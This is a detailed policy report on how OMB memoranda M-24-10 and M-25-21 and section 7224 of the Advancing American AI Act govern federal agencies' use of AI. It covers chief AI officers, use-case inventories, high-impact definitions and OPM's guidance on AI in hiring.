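# How the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI: section 7224 of the Advancing American AI Act and memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21

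## What section 7224 requires and how OMB answered it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. These include rules on the agencies' own use of artificial intelligence, in work ranging from detecting fraudulent benefit claims to identifying criminal suspects. Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, signed the first such rules, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

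The two memoranda have the same basic structure. Both require every agency to name a chief AI officer, who promotes AI in the agency and oversees its risks. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases (a use case is one application of AI to one purpose). When an AI output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, the agency must follow a set of minimum practices, such as testing and impact assessment, or stop using the AI.

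GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed five AI-related statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents that contained requirements for federal agencies. Two of the statutes matter most for OMB's memoranda: the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Congress ordered the rules in the 2020 Act. Section 7224 of the 2022 Act adds conditions to that order, although its heading, "Principles and policies for use of artificial intelligence in government", could give the impression that it contains the order itself.

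### Whom a memorandum binds

An OMB memorandum is a signed letter from the office's director to the heads of executive departments and agencies, and it binds only them. OMB traced its power to make binding policy on information technology to long-standing federal information statutes, 44 U.S.C. 3501–3521, in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10.

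In M-24-10, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Young states in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) keeps those words. A person who lost a benefit because an agency skipped a required test would therefore have to base a lawsuit on other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process, which neither memorandum changes. OMB evidently expected some litigation, since the same footnote makes every requirement severable, so that if a court blocks one, the rest stay in force.

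The consequences for an agency that doesn't comply are less clear. OMB reviews every agency's budget, and some commenters wanted it to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit in advance to this one, which neither the statutes nor the executive orders specified.

### The text of the two statutes

The notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section (40 U.S.C. 11301) contain the enacted text of both Acts. Section 104(a) of the AI in Government Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, gave the OMB director 270 days to issue a memorandum to the head of each agency. The memorandum has to:

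- inform agency policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
- identify best practices for finding and mitigating discriminatory impact or bias;
- provide a template for the plans that agencies must then write.

Section 104(c) gives each agency 180 days after OMB issues or updates the memorandum to publish a plan for achieving consistency with it. An agency may instead publish a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to. Section 104(d) requires OMB to update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

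Congress used mild language in section 104(a), asking OMB to inform, recommend and identify. The orders to test AI systems or switch them off came from OMB and appear nowhere in section 104.

Congress enacted section 7224 two years later, on 23 December 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to the entry for the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI law. Subsection (a) builds on the 2020 duty by requiring the director to consider certain material "when developing the guidance required under section 104(a)". This material includes a report on responsible AI by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, and the principles in Executive Order 13960, a 2020 presidential order on AI in government. The director must also consider input from the General Services Administration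 (the government's central purchasing agency), interagency councils, and experts from academia, industry and the privacy and civil rights fields. The duty is a light one, because OMB may still depart from the material after considering it.

Subsections (b) and (c) concern only the Department of Homeland Security. The Secretary had 180 days, until 21 June 2023, to issue policies on the department's acquisition and use of AI, with full consideration of privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and security against misuse. The department's privacy and civil rights officers had to report to Congress on any extra staff or money they would need, and its inspector general had to identify the training its audit staff needed.

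Subsection (d), the most demanding part, gave the OMB director one year to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that contracts for AI meet certain requirements. The contracts must align with the section 104 guidance, address the protection of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, address who owns and secures the data that a contractor handles for the government, and include considerations for securing training data and algorithms against tampering. Under paragraph (d)(1)(B), the means must also address any other issue the director finds relevant "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data and other information". OMB must update the means at least every two years and brief Congress on it annually. Subsection (d) expires on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment.

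### How OMB used the catch-all

Young cited three provisions of the 2022 Act as authority for M-24-10: section 7224(a), the catch-all in section 7224(d)(1)(B), and section 7225, which requires the inventories. The catch-all seems out of place because the rest of its subsection is about contracts, but OMB relied on it in its reply to comments. One commenter doubted that any statute let OMB order agencies to stop using AI that failed the safeguards. OMB answered that section 104 and the catch-all both supported such an order and complemented its older authority over information technology.

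It is arguable whether either AI statute lets OMB order agencies to stop using an AI system. The catch-all helps OMB only if "appropriate use" means appropriate use of AI. The phrase could as easily mean the appropriate use and protection of government data, which would fit the rest of the subsection better and give OMB much less authority. Section 104 is mildly worded and doesn't clearly authorize a stop-use order either. Much of OMB's authority for the order would therefore have to come from its general power over information technology, which doesn't depend on either AI statute.

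Vought cited the Advancing American AI Act differently. He named it without specifying a subsection, alongside the AI in Government Act, which he wrote "required the issuance of this memorandum." M-25-21 mentions section 7224 by number only once, where OMB promises revised guidance on contracts under 7224(d). Vought still kept the order to discontinue AI that does not comply. When subsection (d) expires in December 2027, that order will lose one of the three bases OMB cited for it in 2024, though M-25-21 doesn't expressly rely on the subsection for the order.

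### From the 2020 order to M-25-21

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. It set nine principles for government AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, reliable and respectful of the nation's values. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month, required OMB to publish a draft of its memorandum by late June 2021 and issue the final text by 23 September 2021. OMB missed both deadlines by more than two years.

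The draft appeared on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. That order covered AI policy far beyond the agencies' own use. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* reproduces its eight guiding principles, the first of which is that AI must be safe and secure. The order also directed OMB to issue guidance, and it required each agency to have a chief AI officer, a requirement that neither statute contains.

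OMB accepted comments from 2 November to 5 December 2023 and received 208 written submissions. It then moved the deadline for the safeguards from 1 August to 1 December 2024, after many commenters objected that August was too soon. It also required agencies to share custom-built AI code and publish summaries of the waivers they grant from the safeguards. Finally, it moved its lists of uses presumed to be risky into an appendix, where it could revise them more easily.

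OMB also turned down some large requests. Some commenters wanted it to ban certain uses outright, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB answered that the memorandum already directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, and that this left room for beneficial uses. Others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, or a closed list of risky uses. OMB considered its own approach simpler than tiers, and it thought risk depended too much on context for a closed list to work across every agency.

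M-24-10 had been in force for less than ten months when Trump returned to office. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110 through section 2 of Executive Order 14148, according to the U.S. Code notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. The revocation left M-24-10 in place. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on contracts as necessary to make them consistent with the new policy, according to Mondaq's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

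OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. The memorandum accordingly begins with removing barriers to innovation and ends with safeguards. It cites as its authority Executive Order 13960, which predates the Biden administration and whose principles Congress had told OMB to consider.

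M-25-21 does not mention a public comment period of its own. Whether it needed one depends on whether it is a new memorandum or an update to M-24-10. Section 104(b) requires a public draft of "the memorandum" that section 104(a) orders, but section 104(d), on updates, has no such requirement. OMB could arguably skip the step for an update, but skipping it is harder to justify for a new memorandum under section 104(a). Vought described M-25-21 as the memorandum that the Act required.

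### The contract memoranda

The duty in section 7224(d) led to a separate pair of documents. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) supplied the "initial means" nine months after the statutory deadline. It is dated 24 September 2024, and the White House announced its release on 3 October (*OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). Agencies had until 1 November to identify their contracts for AI that affected rights or safety and until 1 December to make them comply. For other AI contracts, the memorandum applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025 onward. Eleven days later, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) rescinded it. The replacement applies only to solicitations from 30 September 2025, and to contract renewals and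 extensions from about the same time, so for roughly six months new solicitations fell under neither memorandum. M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Like M-24-18, it aims to keep agencies from becoming dependent on a single vendor. It also establishes a policy of maximizing the use of American-made AI.

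### Which agencies and systems the rules reach

M-24-10 and M-25-21 have nearly the same scope. Both use the definition of "agency" in 44 U.S.C. 3502(1), as the two statutes do. It includes the military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not GAO, the Federal Election Commission or contractor-run government laboratories. Covering the independent regulators is a gain, because Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 had both left them out. Some duties apply only to the CFO Act agencies, the large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act.

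Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards, though both OMB directors encouraged them to follow the practices. Section 7228 of the 2022 Act also exempts them from the entire Act. The Defense Department has a narrower exemption. It does not have to inventory its use cases individually, but it must apply the safeguards to AI outside national security systems.

Neither memorandum covers those systems, which are broadly the ones used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Commenters on the 2023 draft feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to exempt AI used for policing or immigration. OMB answered that federal law limits which systems qualify, and that Executive Order 14110 required it to exclude those that do. Neither section 104 nor section 7224 contains such an exclusion. After Trump revoked the order, Vought kept the exclusion on the ground that other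 policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, govern these systems.

Four agency activities are also outside the rules:

- regulating how others use AI;
- evaluating an AI product because its provider is the target of an investigation;
- developing general standards for testing AI;
- research, unless it aims at an AI application for the agency itself.

The second exclusion covers only an agency's examination of an AI tool to see whether the tool breaks the law. If the agency uses the same tool to investigate somebody else, the memorandum applies.

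The memoranda also do not cover state and local governments, even when they spend federal money. Commenters asked OMB to attach the safeguards to federal grants, but OMB only encouraged agencies to consider them when setting grant criteria. A state office that uses AI to decide claims in a federally funded program therefore has no duties under either memorandum.

Within these limits, the rules cover a wide range of technology. Both memoranda use the definition of AI in the defense authorization act for 2019 and add that no system is too simple to count as AI. But they exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

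### What Congress fixed and what a president can change

The law requires little of this. OMB must maintain and update a memorandum that addresses barriers to AI use, officials' responsibilities and discriminatory impact, and agencies must publish their plans. The law also requires the inventories and the contract rules, but only for five-year terms, the first of which ends in December 2027.

OMB itself wrote the parts that constrain agencies most. They include the definition of which AI needs safeguards, the safeguards themselves, the deadlines, the power to waive the safeguards and the order to stop using AI that doesn't comply. An administration can rewrite all of these without a vote in Congress, as Vought did by signing M-25-21 in April 2025. The requirement on discriminatory impact comes closest to a statutory minimum, but Congress asked only for best practices there.

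Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis tried to put more requirements into law with the PREPARED for AI Act, which they introduced in June 2024. According to AGORA's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), the bill would have required agencies to classify their AI uses by risk, evaluate and monitor them, and stop some entirely, including emotion detection, which OMB had declined to ban three months earlier. The Senate's homeland security committee reported the bill with replacement wording on 16 December 2024, according to the bill text (U.S. Congress, 2024).

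A House bill, H.R. 7532, also got through committee. It would have added a subchapter on the governance of AI systems to title 44, which contains the information statutes that give OMB its general authority (AGORA, *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act*). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, three months before Vought replaced M-24-10. In August 2025, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a narrower amendment on testing the AI that agencies buy and recommending risk management policies to agency heads (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

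## Appointing officials and publishing plans and inventories

An agency covered by the memoranda first names officials, then writes plans and policies, and lists its AI use cases every year. These duties are among the 94 government-wide AI requirements that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted in July 2025. M-25-21 set new deadlines, so an agency that had done everything M-24-10 required had to repeat most of the steps between June and December 2025.

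| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline under M-24-10 | Deadline under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | Every agency | 27 May 2024 | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies | 27 May 2024 | 2 July 2025 |
| Convene the Chief AI Officer Council | OMB | None | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | 28 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan | Every agency | 24 September 2024, then every two years until 2036 | 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 |
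| Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Every agency | None | 29 December 2025 |
| Write a generative AI policy | Every agency | None | 29 December 2025 |
| Submit a use case inventory to OMB | Every agency except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Yearly (16 December in 2024) | Yearly (22 December in 2025) |

### The chief AI officer

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both gave agency heads 60 days to name a chief AI officer. At a CFO Act agency, the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. At other agencies, M-24-10 required at least grade GS-15, the top of the government's main pay scale, and M-25-21 lowered the minimum to GS-14. Under both memoranda, the officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary.

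An agency may appoint an existing official, such as its chief information officer, as chief AI officer if that person has significant expertise in AI. For CFO Act agencies, M-24-10 also required that AI, rather than data or IT in general, be a primary role of the officer. M-25-21 dropped this condition, which makes it easier to give the post as an extra title to someone with another full-time job.

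The duties changed more than the rank. Young listed 21 of them, under headings for coordination, innovation and risk. The officer had to run a program for managing AI risks, assess risks where necessary, and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. The officer also had to promote equity and inclusion in the agency's AI governance and favor uses of AI that led to equitable outcomes. Vought listed ten duties, starting with promoting AI adoption, and none of them mentions equity.

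The drop from 21 to ten makes the change look larger than it is, because one of Vought's ten entries contains five duties on high-impact AI, meaning uses that require safeguards under M-25-21. The officer must set up a process for identifying these uses, monitor how they perform, oversee compliance, arrange independent reviews and keep a central record. The officer still oversees the safeguards, but has no explicit duty to run a risk program for all of the agency's AI.

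Many chief AI officers have already left the post. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, studied 27 of them and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. Some would have left with the Biden administration anyway, but departures continued in 2026. Greg Barbaccia, whom an OMB spokesperson called both federal chief information officer and chief AI officer, planned to leave at the end of August, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*. In August, Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer was also leaving, amid a series of other resignations. When one person is both chief information officer and chief AI officer, their departure leaves both posts vacant. An agency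 must tell OMB within 30 days when its chief AI officer changes or the post becomes vacant, but neither memorandum limits how long a vacancy may last.

### The governance board and the council

Each CFO Act agency must also have a board of senior officials, which may be an existing body, to govern its use of AI. As in 2024, the deputy secretary chairs the board and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Under M-24-10, nobody else was supposed to take these roles, and the full board, including the deputy secretary, had to meet at least twice a year. M-25-21 omits both rules, so an agency could comply with the letter of the memorandum by convening its board once.

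Vought also shortened the list of people who must sit on the board. He kept officials for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Officials for procurement, personnel, customer experience, program evaluation and the programs that use the AI now have to attend only "when relevant". He removed equity officials from the list and dropped Young's suggestion that agencies consider including the inspector general's office. Because civil rights and privacy officials remain, the board should still include someone whose job is to object on behalf of the people an AI system affects.

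The Chief AI Officer Council coordinates this work across the government. Its basis under M-24-10 was Executive Order 14110, which Trump had since revoked, so Vought based the council on M-25-21 instead. OMB chairs it, and its members include the chief AI officers of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. It develops shared templates and technical resources and promotes good examples of AI use. Young had also wanted agencies to share lessons on involving affected communities and on responding to AI incidents that harmed someone, but M-25-21 omits both tasks. The council will end in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

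### Who may accept a risk

M-24-10 made the chief AI officer primarily responsible, on behalf of the agency head, for carrying out the memorandum. M-25-21 spreads responsibility more widely by requiring agencies to enable trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, reduce and accept the risks of AI use cases. Accepting a risk means approving an AI use while knowing what could still go wrong. For high-impact AI, the official does this by signing the impact assessment, which describes the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects.

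Vought's reason was speed, since a program manager can decide faster than a department-wide office. The manager may also understand the program better. But OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the AI's mission outcome, and such officials have an interest in seeing it deployed. M-25-21 partly addresses this by requiring a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The signing official must receive the reviewer's comments, but the memorandum doesn't require the official to resolve them. The chief AI officer can still step in by classifying a use as high-impact, and only that officer can waive a safeguard.

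### Strategies, compliance plans and policies

An AI strategy explains how an agency will remove barriers to using AI and get better at using it. Both memoranda require CFO Act agencies to cover in their strategies their most important current and planned uses, infrastructure, workforce and future investments. In M-24-10, Young also asked how agencies would encourage diverse perspectives and judge whether an AI use met their equity goals. In M-25-21, Vought removed these questions, required agencies to follow an OMB template, and asked them to show how their AI investments benefit the American people.

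Young had allowed agencies a year for their strategies, and Vought allowed 180 days. Young's deadline, 28 March 2025, fell only six days before Vought replaced M-24-10. Agencies may also need to rewrite their strategies for internal reasons. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was reworking its strategy in September 2026 while reorganizing its technology office.

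The rule on compliance plans is the same in both memoranda because it comes from the AI in Government Act. Both memoranda also require the plans to cover updates to an agency's own AI principles. Under M-24-10, agencies would have written their second plans in September 2026, but M-25-21 moved the date to September 2025. The next plans are due by 30 September 2027, or sooner if OMB updates the memorandum before April 2027.

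An agency could not reuse its M-24-10 plan unchanged in 2025. It had to describe different duties for its chief AI officer and replace its process for identifying rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with one for identifying high-impact AI. Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI were the two categories that needed safeguards in 2024. The agency could keep or delete its arrangements for equity officials and twice-yearly board meetings.

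M-25-21 also turned some of Young's recommendations into tasks with a deadline. Young had advised agencies to improve their IT infrastructure, check their data for quality and bias, update their cybersecurity processes and set safeguards for generative AI. Vought gave every agency 270 days to update its policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy where necessary. It is less clear whether agencies must also develop a generative AI policy. The main text says that they "should", but the memorandum's table of required actions includes the policy with the same 270-day deadline, and GAO treats it as a requirement.

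### What goes into the inventory

OMB decides the format of the yearly inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list AI uses that were in development, in trials, in operation or recently retired, and to include a use when in doubt. Agencies had to submit the list to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish it by 28 January 2026. The administration postponed publication from 2 December because of the 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

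The inventory, like the memoranda, excludes national security systems and most research. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public list if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for example when a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. OMB ruled out some other reasons for withholding a use, including avoiding embarrassment.

For 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, generating code, sorting email and unlocking phones by facial recognition. An agency confirms that it has such uses but describes one individually only if it is high-impact. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated uses. OMB said its statutory obligations prevented it from dropping the common uses entirely. That is debatable, because the 2022 Act's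 definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI inside them. The Act's examples of such products, word processors and map navigation, are both on OMB's list.

M-24-10 also required agencies to publish annual totals for AI uses they did not list individually, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the safeguards. This rule covered the Defense Department as well as uses that other agencies withheld. M-25-21 does not repeat the rule, but the 2025 instructions keep a small part of it. If an agency withholds a use that has a waiver, it must still count that use in a published total and say how many safeguards it waived. Otherwise, the Defense Department does not have to publish how many AI uses it has, and civilian agencies do not have to publish how many they keep off their lists.

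### How many uses agencies reported

News reports disagree about how fast the inventory grew because OMB published two totals for 2024. On 17 December, the day after submissions were due, the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. A January 2025 update added 376 uses from the Justice, Transportation and Education departments and the National Credit Union Administration, raising the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

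The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, measured against the final 2024 total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% because it uses the incomplete 2024 total of 1,757. OMB does not appear to have published a 2026 total by early December of that year.

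| Agency | Uses in the final 2024 inventory | Uses in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 |
| All reporting agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 |

Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA told FedScoop that it went from 18 uses to 425 because it changed its reporting, mainly by including research and development projects, and that its use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%. Many listed uses are also not in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counted 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting, about half the total, and FedScoop found that agencies had retired roughly 9%.

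But the total misses a lot of everyday AI use. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency can report such use collectively, no matter how many employees rely on it. Brookings pointed out that the inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used in its own work.

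### The quality of the inventories

GAO examined the inventories in December 2023, when they listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and found incomplete and inaccurate data. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct their inventories. According to GAO, the agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July 2025. The Transportation Department carried out one of these by sending OMB its compliance plan. OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors for the 2025 review.

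Later inventories still have some of the same problems. Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. Some agencies did not give their uses the permanent identification numbers that OMB requires, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name to see what had changed between 2024 and 2025. It matched just over 1,000 uses this way. Some descriptions are too short to be useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted an FBI tool whose output the inventory describes only as "text".

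### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, is a CFO Act agency and so has every duty in the first table except convening the council. It published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Its officials believed until 2023 that they had no AI uses to report. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, which they blamed on missing documentation and staff turnover, ExecutiveGov reported. That year, Senator Joni Ernst wrote to ask the agency why it had left out AI it had publicly said it used to detect loan fraud.

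The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, about two months late, listing seven uses that the agency described as far from full implementation. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency's inspector general reported in late September that the SBA had not convened its governance board, which was almost 15 months overdue. The inspector general also found that the SBA had not finished its strategy or compliance plan, each due a year earlier, and had no generative AI policy.

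Meanwhile, the SBA was acquiring AI. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the inventory. SBA managers said they had spent the past year on IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability to prepare for more advanced tools. The inspector general replied that these investments were more likely to succeed with proper AI governance. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which the inspector general will close when the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

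## Deciding which AI uses need safeguards

Once an agency knows what AI it uses, it must decide which uses need the minimum practices. Under both memoranda, it compares each use with a definition, then checks whether the use is on a list of purposes that OMB presumes to be risky. If it is, the agency either applies the minimum practices or makes a determination, a written finding that the use does not meet the definition.

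### The three definitions

In M-24-10, Young defined two categories, and a use could fall into both. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on that person's or entity's:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, including access to education, housing, credit and employment;
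- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare.

AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

Vought merged the two categories in M-25-21. High-impact AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on:

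- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

The environment is no longer on the list, so AI that controls industrial emissions now counts only if it also affects something else on the list, such as human health. But the new definition is wider in one respect, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person. Under M-24-10, an agency could have argued that AI that forecasts which neighborhoods will have the most crime was not rights-impacting, because the forecast does not identify specific people. An agency can no longer make that argument under M-25-21.

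### What counts as a principal basis

Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". Suppose an agency's AI scores loan applications and the agency rejects everyone below a cutoff. The score decides the outcome, so it is a principal basis. If the AI instead marks the pages that show an applicant's income, and a loan officer reads the file and decides, the output only informs the decision. The hard cases are in between, such as when an officer may overrule the score but almost never does.

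Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area without meeting the definition, provided its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. To classify the loan score correctly, the agency would need to know how officers use it, which it can't learn from the software alone.

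The phrase "a principal basis" in M-25-21 also allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. Brookings describes the test as whether AI is "the principal basis", which is narrower. An agency that applied the narrower version would wrongly exempt from the safeguards AI that was one of two equally important grounds for a decision.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, since AI often works by informing a person. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. But that standard would also cover the tool that only marks pages, so agencies would have to test and assess many more systems. Both memoranda acknowledge that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but they don't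 require the safeguards in that case.

### The lists of presumed uses

M-24-10 listed 14 purposes that OMB presumed to affect safety and 14 that it presumed to affect rights, with the same medical entry on both lists. M-25-21 has a single list of 15. It still covers critical infrastructure, vehicles and robots, medical care, law enforcement, immigration, biometric identification, government benefits and federal employment, and it adds the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams.

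The 2025 list no longer names several purposes that were on the earlier ones:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure;
- detecting emotions, thoughts, impairment or deception;
- copying a person's voice or likeness without consent;
- education, including admissions, cheating detection and student aid;
- adoption, child custody and child protection;
- screening tenants and valuing homes;
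- credit scoring and deciding whom to audit;
- workplace surveillance;
- controlling industrial emissions and waste.

A use that isn't listed can still meet the definition of high-impact AI. For example, AI used to decide who gets federal student aid affects access to education, so it is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But an agency can conclude that an unlisted use is not high-impact without first having to rebut a presumption.

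The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing a tool that would read essays from applicants for health-worker scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring", according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. HHS put the tool in one of the two risk categories in 2024. In 2025 the department did not list it even as presumed high-impact, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions about its inventory. If the first score determines which essays people read closely, the tool arguably still meets the definition of high-impact.

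Vought also changed what triggers the presumption. Under M-24-10, it applied when an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. AI that strongly influenced a parole decision was therefore presumed rights-impacting, and the agency had to show that it was not a principal basis for the decision. The 2025 list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis. If the list is read literally, an agency that thinks its parole tool falls short of that test has no presumption to rebut and nothing to document. Agencies have generally not read it that way. Many have reported uses as presumed high-impact and then exempted them because the AI was not a principal basis.

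### Rebutting the presumption

M-25-21 makes it easier to rebut the presumption.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the determination | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate it | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What the determination needs | A documented risk assessment of the system and its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB receives it | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text |
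| Yearly confirmation that it is still valid | Required | Not required |
| Public summary with reasons | Required | Required |

The chief AI officer used to make these decisions. Other officials now make them, and the chief AI officer can overrule them but must first notice a problem. The official who decides may also run the program that would use the AI, as is also the case with accepting risks.

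M-25-21 is inconsistent about what agencies must report directly to OMB. Its table of required actions lists both determinations and waivers, but the paragraph the table cites covers only waivers. The paragraph is probably the better guide, since OMB's 2025 reporting instructions provide a form for waivers and none for determinations. OMB can still see many determinations in the inventories, where agencies can label a use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

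### AI that screens job applicants

Hiring is one area where agencies found the test difficult. M-25-21 lists "pre-employment screening" and hiring, so AI that sorts applicants for federal jobs would seem to be high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised on 27 August 2026 that this is often not the case. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) identifies four uses that are generally not high-impact:

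- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions;
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by screening résumés and summarizing candidates;
- checking files for missing documents before a final job offer;
- analyzing completed hires in aggregate.

Résumé screening is the most contentious of these because it directly affects who gets a job. OPM accepts that hiring decisions affect access to employment, so its argument depends on the principal-basis test. It reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. The official must consider the whole application and base the decision on it. OPM says the agency should treat the use as high-impact if officials merely approve the AI's output or record reasons that only restate the AI's.

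OPM's reading fits the definition with those conditions, but the conditions also limit how much time the AI can save. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. If an official reviews every application, AI can save time only on searching and note-taking. Reading only the 50 that the AI ranks highest would save far more time, but nobody would have independently reviewed the other 950, and the AI's output would be a principal basis for rejecting them. That use would be high-impact under OPM's own conditions.

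Agencies have a reason to save time by reviewing fewer applications. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and the administration's target is 80. An agency could review every application at first, document that the AI is not high-impact, and then gradually review fewer. OPM's model wording for determinations addresses this by committing the agency to reconsider that determination if audits show that the reviews are not working as documented, but OPM doesn't require agencies to use the wording.

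OPM's appendix applies similar reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. In OPM's view, the AI is typically not a principal basis if an official reviews the application and can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. This view is harder to reconcile with the definition, because the score still determines the candidate's rank even if the official confirms that it follows from the plan, and that rank can decide who is considered further.

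OPM's memo does not bind agencies to its conclusions. OPM consulted OMB but describes the assessments as its own views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two memos conflict. An agency that agrees with OPM about a listed use must still document its determination to the chief AI officer.

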